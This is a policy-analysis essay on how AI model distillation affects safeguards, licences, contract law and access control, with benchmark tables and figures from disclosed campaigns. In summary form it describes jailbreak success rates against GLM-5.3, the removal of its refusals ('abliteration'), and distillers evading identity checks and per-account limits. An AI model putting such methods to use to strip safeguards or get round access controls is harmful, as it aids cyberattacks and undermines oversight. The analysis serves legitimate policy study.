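Even when the student refuses fairly well, the absence of the teacher's classifiers, logs and account bans lowers the risk to a malicious user. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) contrasts hackers who use ChatGPT, whom OpenAI is likely to detect and ban, with hackers who run GLM-5.2, an open model from the Beijing company Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China), on their own machines. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that fear of exposure had been limiting attackers' use of the best models, since a provider could read everything they asked. This is an opinion about motives and is hard to test, but attackers who run a downloaded model don't have to send their requests to a provider.

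The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, downloaded one such model, GLM-5.2, and tested it on CAISI's own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of 10 tasks that had no stated malicious purpose but required it to work step by step towards exploiting a known software flaw, with up to 300 turns for each. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

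UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, reached a similar result for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network, and its limited ability restrained it more than its refusals did. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

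American developers accuse both Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic named Moonshot in February, and said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, that Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. But the government tests can't show how distillation affected either company's safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on and the Chinese models without any, because that is how a user would encounter each. This comparison is right for judging what a later user can do, but to measure what the student inherited, CAISI would also need the refusal rates of the teacher without its classifiers and of the student before distillation.

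The results do fit the training-data explanation. GLM-5.2 refused requests that sounded malicious but accepted exploit work that looked like ordinary programming, roughly as expected of a student model trained on a lot of programming and fairly few refusals. Zhipu could have produced the same pattern without copying another model.

### The terms attached to the copy

A person who downloads a student gets a licence from the distiller, and that licence may forbid very little. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2's successor under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the work for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. It therefore has no counterpart to Anthropic's bans on weapons work, tracking without consent and unauthorised training, or to Anthropic's regional rules.

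DeepSeek also chose the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025. A month earlier, it had released V3 under a licence that forbade all military use, which as written is stricter than OpenAI's ban on weapons work. A distiller's licence can therefore restrict uses, but Anthropic could not sue over a breach of DeepSeek's licence, and DeepSeek would struggle to detect a breach on someone else's computer.

Chinese developers that have tightened their terms seem to have done so for money. Newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that followed a seven-month investigation begun in April 2026. This requirement brings the distiller revenue but doesn't stop a small weapons company from using the model.

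### The claims about Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Anyone can now download the weights.

Several parties have since made claims about how dangerous the model is, but they don't all measure the same thing. Zhipu's figures are in the *GLM-5.3* model card. Anthropic's analysis is *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) presents Anthropic's scores alongside those that CAISI published on 17 September. The security company Irregular ran its own tests, which AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks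 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| Who measured | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | ExploitBench, with credit for partial exploits | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
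| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | Highest it has recorded for an open model |

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 looks nearly equal to an American model in Anthropic's scores but far behind in CAISI's because they compared it with different models. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier and given only to selected defenders, while CAISI compared it with the best American model available in September. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier and called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

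Anthropic's most damaging claims are about the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report bypassing them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude with its safeguards in place. They also made a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the original scored about 90 percent on each of three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while the altered version scored 3, 2 and 12 percent. According to Vonk, the work took about 2,200 hours of processor time, cost roughly $4,400, and did not lower the model's score on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. Other people put modified versions online within days of the release.

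The House Homeland Security Committee repeats the two main claims, that the model's exploits are comparable to Mythos Preview's and that removing its safeguards costs "a few thousand dollars in compute". It attributes the first claim to an American developer. The second matches Anthropic's estimate so closely that it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and, as Vonk points out, profits from the view that closed models are safer. Its statement that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" also needs qualifying, because a model that scores 90 percent on three refusal tests does have safeguards. Anthropic's evidence shows only that someone determined to remove those safeguards can do so. CAISI, which doesn't share Anthropic's commercial interest, gave the same warning about open models in general in July.

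The model is still expensive to run. Its model card lists 753 billion parameters, and Vonk notes that it needs data-centre hardware. Removing the refusals is therefore a small part of an attacker's costs, and the remaining barrier is the price of renting the machines.

None of these tests measures how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from American models. Zhipu says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and made all the gains in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Distillation usually happens at that stage, but so does a laboratory's own reinforcement learning, so the statement neither supports nor refutes Anthropic's accusation.

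### Whether copying makes the difference

A distiller can add safeguards of its own. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Customers of Zhipu's hosted service may therefore face real restrictions, though they are Zhipu's own rather than any American developer's. People who download the weights can avoid these restrictions.

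Wright objects that this is true of every open-weight model, and that the focus on Chinese laboratories obscures a commercial fight between American companies that publish their weights and those that don't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models are easier to make safe because more people can study them. Meta, Microsoft and others endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Outside scrutiny can expose flaws, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants to use a flaw has no reason to install the fix.

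Wright is correct that an attacker can strip the refusals from a model whether its maker trained it honestly or on stolen answers. But the two cases differ in who decided to release the capability. When Meta publishes a model, it gives up control over its own work and can weigh the consequences first. Anthropic had decided against a general release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. If Zhipu built GLM-5.3's hacking skills partly from American models' answers, distillation shortened that head start by undoing a restriction the developer had chosen. If Zhipu developed those skills itself, no American acceptable-use policy applied to them, and even perfect enforcement would have left attackers with the same model.

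## Writing terms that a court would enforce

A developer that catches a distiller can sue on the agreement the distiller accepted. The outcome would depend partly on how the developer drafted that agreement and partly on copyright and competition law, which it can't control. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, analyse both and think that much of what developers write would fail in an American court. Variant's *License to Distill* applies their analysis to distillers and brings it up to 2026. Variant is an investment firm that regards distillation as a counterweight to the largest laboratories, so it has a reason to find the law lenient. Even so, *License to Distill* concludes that developers have strong claims against anyone who used fake accounts.

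### Getting the customer to agree

American courts mostly enforce online terms if the user had fair notice of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats terms that a user must click to accept ("clickwrap") as binding, but not terms that merely appear somewhere on a website ("browsewrap"). A sign-in page stating that anyone who continues accepts the terms falls between the two. When Henderson and Lemley checked, Claude required new users to accept its terms, and ChatGPT used a sign-in page of this kind.

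A developer may have no contract with someone who uses its model without an account. In October 2024, people could still use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. Earlier that year, a federal court had rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a web data collection company, because Bright Data could gather public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in and so without accepting Meta's terms. A developer that wants a contract with every distiller should therefore require users to create an account and click to accept the terms before they get their first answer. This is easy to do and solves most of the problem of getting users' agreement. A false name on the account doesn't undo the agreement, but the developer has to identify whoever is behind it before it can sue.

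### Access terms and training terms

Developers ask customers for two kinds of promise, and Variant argues that courts would treat them very differently. Access terms govern how a customer gets answers. For example, Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 require accurate account details and forbid sharing credentials or bypassing protective measures, while its commercial terms of June 2025 forbid reselling the service without approval. Training terms govern what the customer does with the answers. The no-competing-model clause is a training term, and its wording varies considerably.

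| Terms | Training that they forbid |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms of use, 2026 | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic, commercial and consumer terms, 2025 | Building competing products, including by training competing models, or helping anyone else to do so |
| Google, Gemini API terms, February 2025 | Developing competing models, or extracting or replicating Google's |
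| Microsoft, services agreement for Copilot, July 2024 | Creating, training or improving any other AI service, directly or indirectly |
| Meta, Llama 2 licence, July 2023 | Improving any other large language model, except Llama 2 and models derived from it |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 licence, July 2024 | None, but the name of a derived model must begin with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek, MIT licence for R1, January 2025 | None |

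A clause that bars only competing models is on its face a promise not to compete, which courts distrust. Microsoft's wording looks less like such a promise because it covers every AI service, but that breadth also rules out many harmless projects, so neither wording is clearly safer.

OpenAI and Anthropic also assign their customers whatever rights they hold in outputs, "if any", and Google says it won't claim ownership. They presumably do this because customers want to own what they pay for, but it means a developer is trying to control text that it has said belongs to someone else.

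Meta's position is different because it releases the weights and can't see what people do with them. Its Llama 2 licence banned people from using Llama or its outputs to improve rival models. The Llama 3.1 licence replaced that ban with a naming condition that also covers later versions. Anyone who builds on Llama must start the new model's name with "Llama". Compliance is at least easy to check. DeepSeek named one of its student models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which on a plain reading breaks the condition because "Llama" isn't at the start.

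A licence like Meta's normally gets its force from copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores them is copying without permission, which is infringement. If the weights have no copyright, the owner cannot sue for infringement. People also re-upload open models with the terms changed or removed, so the next person to download them may never see or accept the original conditions. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of the first Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

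### From a customer to a stranger's model

Suppose a tutoring company with an Anthropic account collects 200,000 of Claude's answers to physics problems and posts them as a public dataset. A laboratory that has never opened an account downloads the dataset and trains a model on it.

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. Copyright and patent owners can sue someone they have no contract with, but the laboratory in this example owes Anthropic nothing under the contract because it never agreed to it. Anthropic could try to show that the laboratory commissioned the dataset and so acted together with the tutoring company. Without such evidence, Anthropic has a contract claim only against the company that posted the file.

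Even that claim was doubtful in early 2025, according to Henderson and Lemley, because developers generally didn't forbid customers to share answers. Anthropic's ban on helping others and OpenAI's November 2026 policy, which covers customers who prepare training material for someone else, fit the problem better. But the tutoring company could reply that it published physics solutions for students and helped nobody in particular. It also probably couldn't afford to pay for the effects of a rival model.

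Courts have sometimes allowed a seller to attach a condition to a physical object or a copy of a program, so that it binds whoever holds it. Henderson and Lemley see no equivalent for AI outputs, because the condition would have to attach to property, and the developer claims none in the text.

The usual substitute is a pass-on clause, which requires a business customer to have its own users agree to the developer's conditions. Variant expects American laboratories to sell more through negotiated business contracts partly for this reason. The clause should also let the developer enforce the users' promises directly, since otherwise only the customer might be able to. It still doesn't bind anyone who obtains the answers without agreeing to any terms.

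Legislators have relied on pass-on clauses too. Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers that license out a generative system must contractually require licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open models, because the developer may have no enforceable licence to revoke.

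The chain can be longer than in the physics example. Variant says that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, distilled open Chinese models for its Inkling model. If those Chinese models had learned from Claude, Inkling could have some of Claude's abilities without Thinking Machines ever sending Claude a request. Anthropic could easily bring Thinking Machines before an American court but would have very little to sue it for.

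### Choosing a remedy

A developer can close a customer's account without going to court. For anything more, it must show what it lost from the breach, which is difficult when the customer paid for every answer. Contract damages aim to put the developer where it would have been had the customer kept the promise. If the promise was not to train a rival model, the developer must estimate how much it would have sold had that model not existed, and nobody can do that with much confidence.

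The social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling posts by X's users. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup accepted that X's terms applied to Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim. According to Variant, the only loss X had described in enough detail came from the copying and sale of posts, and the judge held that copyright law barred X from recovering for that loss. He found X's complaints about strained servers too vague.

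A contract can fix the damages for a breach in advance, provided that the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. A developer would probably do better to attach such a sum to the access terms than to the training clause, because the cost of investigating a fake account is easy to estimate and has nothing to do with copying. That cost is also small compared with the value of a frontier model, so the sum would deter a student with a scraper much more than it would a well-funded laboratory.

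Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 penalised violations in another way. They transferred ownership of outputs only to users who complied with the terms, so in theory a distiller never owned the answers it trained on. This penalty has an effect only if outputs can be owned at all.

### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Henderson and Lemley first consider whether copyright protects a model's answers. American copyright protects works by human authors, and the Copyright Office said in 2023 that it won't register material that a machine produced without a person's creative control. The office compared prompting a machine to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Variant cites Ginsburg and Budiardjo, who argued in 2019 that the people who build a machine or ask it for a work are often involved enough to count as the work's authors. But this would hardly help OpenAI or Anthropic,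 which have assigned their rights in the outputs to customers.

The developer can't rely on copyright in the weights either. The weights are numbers set by an automated process, and they serve a function rather than express anything to a reader. McCabe (2026), formerly chief intellectual-property counsel at the outsourcing company Genpact, agrees in *Shadow Derivatives* and traces the principle to an 1879 Supreme Court decision that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system didn't cover the system itself. This matters for Llama, whose users copy the weights. Someone distilling Claude never sees its weights, so Anthropic would have to argue that Claude's answers are adaptations of them, much as a film is an adaptation of a novel.

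That leaves the contract, which copyright law may override. State law governs contracts, but federal law displaces it in areas that Congress has reserved for itself, which is known as pre-emption. The Copyright Act pre-empts state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and most courts hold that it can do so even when the material itself has no copyright. Otherwise companies could use contracts to restrict the use of material that Congress had deliberately left free.

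Federal appeals courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that the two differ in kind, because a contract claim requires proof that the defendant agreed to something. Many courts follow that decision. The Second Circuit, in New York, took a stricter view in 2022, in a case where Genius, a song lyrics website, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim merely duplicated copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a developer suing a distiller would be in almost exactly the same position as Genius.

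Judge Alsup relied on another form of pre-emption against X, under which even a claim that differs from copyright fails if enforcing it would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. In his view, X was using mass-market terms to build a private copyright system over posts it didn't own, with no room for fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A developer that gives away its outputs and then forbids people to train on them could face the same criticism.

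There are decent replies to the pre-emption argument. According to Variant, the law professor Guy Rub reviewed four decades of decisions and found that courts usually let contract claims survive the first form of pre-emption. The leading cases in which contract claims failed involved free public websites, whereas an API customer pays for access, and even strict courts tend not to treat promises to pay as pre-empted. Judge Alsup excluded contracts negotiated between sophisticated companies from his ruling. X and Bright Data settled in June 2025 before any appeal, so his reasoning remains that of one trial judge.

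A newer ruling also favours developers, although it went against Anthropic. Reddit sued Anthropic in state court for scraping its site in breach of its terms. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026 the federal judge rejected that argument for every claim and sent the case back to state court. The ruling settles only which court should hear the dispute, and Anthropic has argued again in state court that copyright law pre-empts Reddit's claims. If Reddit's terms survive there, Anthropic's own terms would look safer too.

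The word "mirage" therefore seems too strong for the terms of a paid API, though it may suit those attached to a free website or a downloaded model. McCabe doesn't think such terms are illegitimate in general, but he wants judges to look harder at any that give a company exclusive control over what copyright law leaves unowned.

Courts will probably enforce use restrictions more readily than the no-competing-model clause. A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code concerns harm to others, not copying, and Henderson and Lemley think courts will have policy reasons to enforce it. But they expect companies to enforce the anticompetitive terms first, because companies have a commercial interest in doing so.

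The clause against building competing models also faces a challenge under competition law. Henderson and Lemley note that California voids agreements not to compete, and California law governs Anthropic's terms for all consumers and for business customers outside Europe. Variant is more cautious, citing a 2020 decision in which California's Supreme Court judged restraints between businesses by their overall effect on competition. Under that test, a distiller would have to show harm to the whole market, which is difficult when several laboratories compete and open models are easy to download. The distiller's best argument might be that several leading developers impose much the same clause.

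Henderson and Lemley's last argument is that developers hardly ever enforce their terms. OpenAI banned a developer that had built an imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and other companies have made threats, but as of early 2025 no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect this is because the claims are weak, but there are other plausible explanations. Closing an account is quick, many distillers are abroad, and, as they point out, a developer that also scrapes the web has reason to fear the precedent it might set. The lack of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence of how a strong case against a paying customer would turn out.

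### Claims outside the contract

A developer would probably add other claims, most of which depend on how the distiller got in.

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The developer must identify the secret and show that the distiller acquired it by improper means, which the federal statute defines to include misrepresentation. Using fake accounts might well count as misrepresentation. Identifying the secret is harder, because the distiller sees only answers that the developer sells to the public. The closest precedent in Variant's survey is a 2020 appeals decision about a rival that used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer would have to argue that millions of answers reveal the secrets behind a model,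 and no court has yet accepted that argument. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a fairly acquired product works, which gives an honest customer a good defence.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, applies to access without authorisation. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't violate it merely by misusing access they lawfully have, so an account holder who only breaks a training clause doesn't violate it. A distiller that returns through new accounts after the developer has banned it is in a much worse legal position, so a developer should tell a distiller plainly that its access has ended. The developer must also prove at least $5,000 in loss. Courts disagree about whether that loss can include the cost of investigating an intrusion or only harm to the computers.

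To prove fraud, a developer would generally have to show that the distiller knowingly made a false statement, that the developer relied on it in granting access, and that this reliance caused a loss. A false name or location could satisfy the first two requirements. If the distiller paid its bills, the loss is again hard to prove.

Other claims divide in the same way. A claim of unjust enrichment is a demand that the defendant give up a benefit it gained unfairly. A court dismissed one against Meta because the authors who sued complained only of copying, whereas Reddit's claim survived the federal judge's review because Reddit alleged bypassed safeguards and misrepresentation. A claim for interference with the developer's servers usually requires harm to the machines. Paid requests don't cause any, since they use capacity the developer is selling. The federal ban on circumventing digital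 locks protects only copyrighted works, so it probably doesn't cover a model's answers.

A developer is most likely to win against the distillers with the worst conduct, but it would have the most trouble collecting damages from them. Anthropic could plausibly win a judgment against the three Chinese laboratories it accused of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but Variant expects that it could rarely enforce one in China and calls such claims "a right without a remedy." A developer would be more likely to collect from a reseller with money in the United States. The weakness of private claims helps explain why developers have asked the government for sanctions and export controls.

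### The charge of inconsistency

Developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in then forbidding others to train on the models' answers. Fortune (2026) similarly compared Anthropic's complaint about Chinese distillers with its earlier agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

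The US government is open to the same charge. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told the court hearing the publishers' case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative." Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, notes that the government calls it a "malicious attack" when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs, and argues that it can't consistently hold both positions.

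The inconsistency could weaken developers' position in court. If Anthropic sued a distiller, it would have to argue that its terms are not pre-empted, after arguing in the Reddit case that Reddit's terms are. Nothing formally prevents this, but its opponents would surely quote its earlier filings.

Developers' best reply is that they object to how distillers obtain the answers, not to learning from them. Anthropic made roughly this argument in February 2026, when it called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but complained of fraudulent accounts and breaches of regional limits. The judge in the authors' case against Anthropic drew a similar distinction. He held that training on the books was fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go forward, and Anthropic paid to settle those claims. By the same reasoning, lying to obtain answers can be wrong even if training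 on them is lawful.

This reply is consistent, but it provides no objection to a customer who opens an account honestly, pays for every answer and then trains a rival model, which is the customer the no-competing-model clause is written to stop. It also exposes Anthropic to Reddit's allegation that the company bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance while scraping.

A second reply is that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace the novels it learned from. Harm to the original's market weighs heavily in fair-use cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied summaries of court decisions from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to train a competing research tool. But people had written those summaries, and the judge limited his ruling to AI that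 doesn't generate text. More importantly, a distiller needs a fair-use defence only if the developer holds copyright in the model's answers, and it probably doesn't.

### Lawsuits by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no model developer is publicly known to have sued a distiller, though a suit could have gone unnoticed. Variant still treated a suit by Anthropic as hypothetical in its analysis, which it published after Anthropic had accused the three laboratories by name.

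Several related cases could settle parts of the law first. Reddit's suit against Anthropic may show whether a website's terms can restrict training at all. In OpenEvidence v. Doximity, filed in Massachusetts in 2025, a medical AI company alleges that a competitor used fake professional credentials to extract its system prompts, the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. The defendant allegedly got access much as it might in a distillation case, but the trade-secret claim is easier to make because the company had kept the text of the prompts secret.

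The legal database company Fastcase has sued Alexi, a customer that used its data for an AI product, for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, among other claims. According to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi denied any breach and said the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for generative AI. In December 2025, Alexi asked the court to restore the arrangement that existed before the suit. The case concerns licensed data rather than a model's answers, but developers can still learn from it when drafting their own terms. A clause that names training leaves a customer much less room to argue about what the parties meant.

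## Controlling who gets access and how much they can query

A lawsuit comes after the distiller has collected the model's answers, and many of the most likely defendants are in China. A developer can act earlier, while the distiller still needs the developer's servers, by checking who its customers are and limiting how many answers they get. Both measures burden honest customers, and distillers have so far found ways around them.

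### Checking customers

A developer can ask a new customer for a phone number, a payment card, an identity document or a live check of the customer's face. It can also refuse connections and cards from excluded countries, and require the companies that resell its models to do the same. A working card shows that somebody will pay, a network address gives the apparent location of a connection, and a passport identifies the person who opened the account, but none of these checks identifies the person who ends up with the model's answers.

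Strict checks on everyone would be slow and intrusive, and would shut out people without the right documents, so Anthropic applies them selectively. According to its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said distillers exploited most often. Those programmes exist for people with little money or unusual needs, so much of the extra burden falls on honest students and researchers.

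Privacy arrangements weaken the checks. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, which keep no record of users' queries. Anthropic found a platform that used such a service to hide the work of life scientists in regions where Claude isn't available. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

There is a large market for this kind of access. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes intermediaries who sell American models to people in mainland China, often for 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. They have found ways past location blocks, phone and card checks, and even checks that involve a live person. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Most of these customers presumably want to use the model, not copy it, but they break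 the same regional rule as a distiller and may look much the same to the developer.

The low prices are partly a result of distillation. Some resellers keep their customers' exchanges and sell them to model makers as training data, which helps pay for the discount. The buyers get this data without having to pass the developer's checks. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on exchanges bought from resellers. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none of MiniMax's.

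Not selling a model to the general public seems to work much better. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use, though it might have missed some. By contrast, seven Chinese laboratories targeted its generally available models between February and September. But restricting sales also denies the model to everyone else. Uren makes the same objection to the export controls that the US government briefly placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026. He thinks they would have stopped Chinese distillation only by stopping nearly everyone from using the models.

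Anthropic favours a compromise for biology in which only vetted users get the most dangerous capabilities. Such a rule protects a capability only if other developers adopt similar ones. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model.

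### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published its first detailed report on distillation campaigns on 23 February 2026. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

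That month, Google also described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. In the same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

Anthropic made its second accusation in a June letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, which Reuters had seen, Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. Uren says the campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June.

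Anthropic's September threat report gives much larger figures, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. The Alibaba count overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. Either most of the Alibaba traffic came after the letter's count ended on 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. If the first explanation is right, Alibaba sent over 2 million exchanges a day in the following eight weeks, and a public accusation in late June did little to stop it.

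The same report describes a change in method. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. It also says that Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, replayed its users' past conversations through Claude. These requests came from people doing real work, and some contained names, company documents and working passwords, so a developer that looks for unnatural questions will have trouble detecting them.

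### How good the evidence is

Anthropic has described its evidence for the February campaigns but released no logs or account lists, and its sample prompt only approximates the ones it saw. It cited matching network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans.

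The September report lists domains and network addresses that outsiders can investigate for a fraudulent dating-app business, but none for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reason for this, since distillers could use such a list to learn which of their accounts and servers it had found. But without one, outsiders must judge Anthropic's claims about the campaigns mostly by their detail and the company's reputation. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) called Anthropic's February report the most detailed of the three companies' accounts, but was careful to describe the traffic as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts."

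Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Fox News that the laboratories' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", although the company couldn't quantify them precisely. He was more certain about the volume, saying "with confidence" that the laboratories "distilled us at scale".

None of the three laboratories had publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported them.

The US government added its own accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It lists the models each company used and describes how the companies spread requests across accounts, cloud companies and resellers. The agencies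 infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work.

The advisory's list of models is hard to reconcile with its dates. It says that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the advisory describes. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but the advisory doesn't say so, and a reader could easily conclude that the original R1 was trained using models that didn't yet exist.

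The advisory's list of models for Moonshot also has problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes openly, so Moonshot needed no account to use it. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But only one distillation case in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the attempts on Fable that it describes are Zhipu's. The agencies may have had other evidence. The general accusation is still plausible because it closely matches the developers' accounts, but anyone using the advisory to penalise a particular company for a particular model should check the details first.

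The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* paraphrases the claim as tacit encouragement, which goes further than the agencies did.

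None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, but China's commerce ministry responded the next day. In the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Defending the technique doesn't answer the agencies' complaint, which was about unauthorised access and scale.

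### Why a limit on each account fails

Developers limit volume by capping requests per minute (a rate limit), capping the total over a day or a month (a quota), and charging for each request. All three normally apply per account, and the figures from the campaigns show why that is a problem.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
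| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February disclosure) | 16 million | 24,000 | not given | 670 | – |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
| Zhipu, cleaning of reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,820 | 280 |

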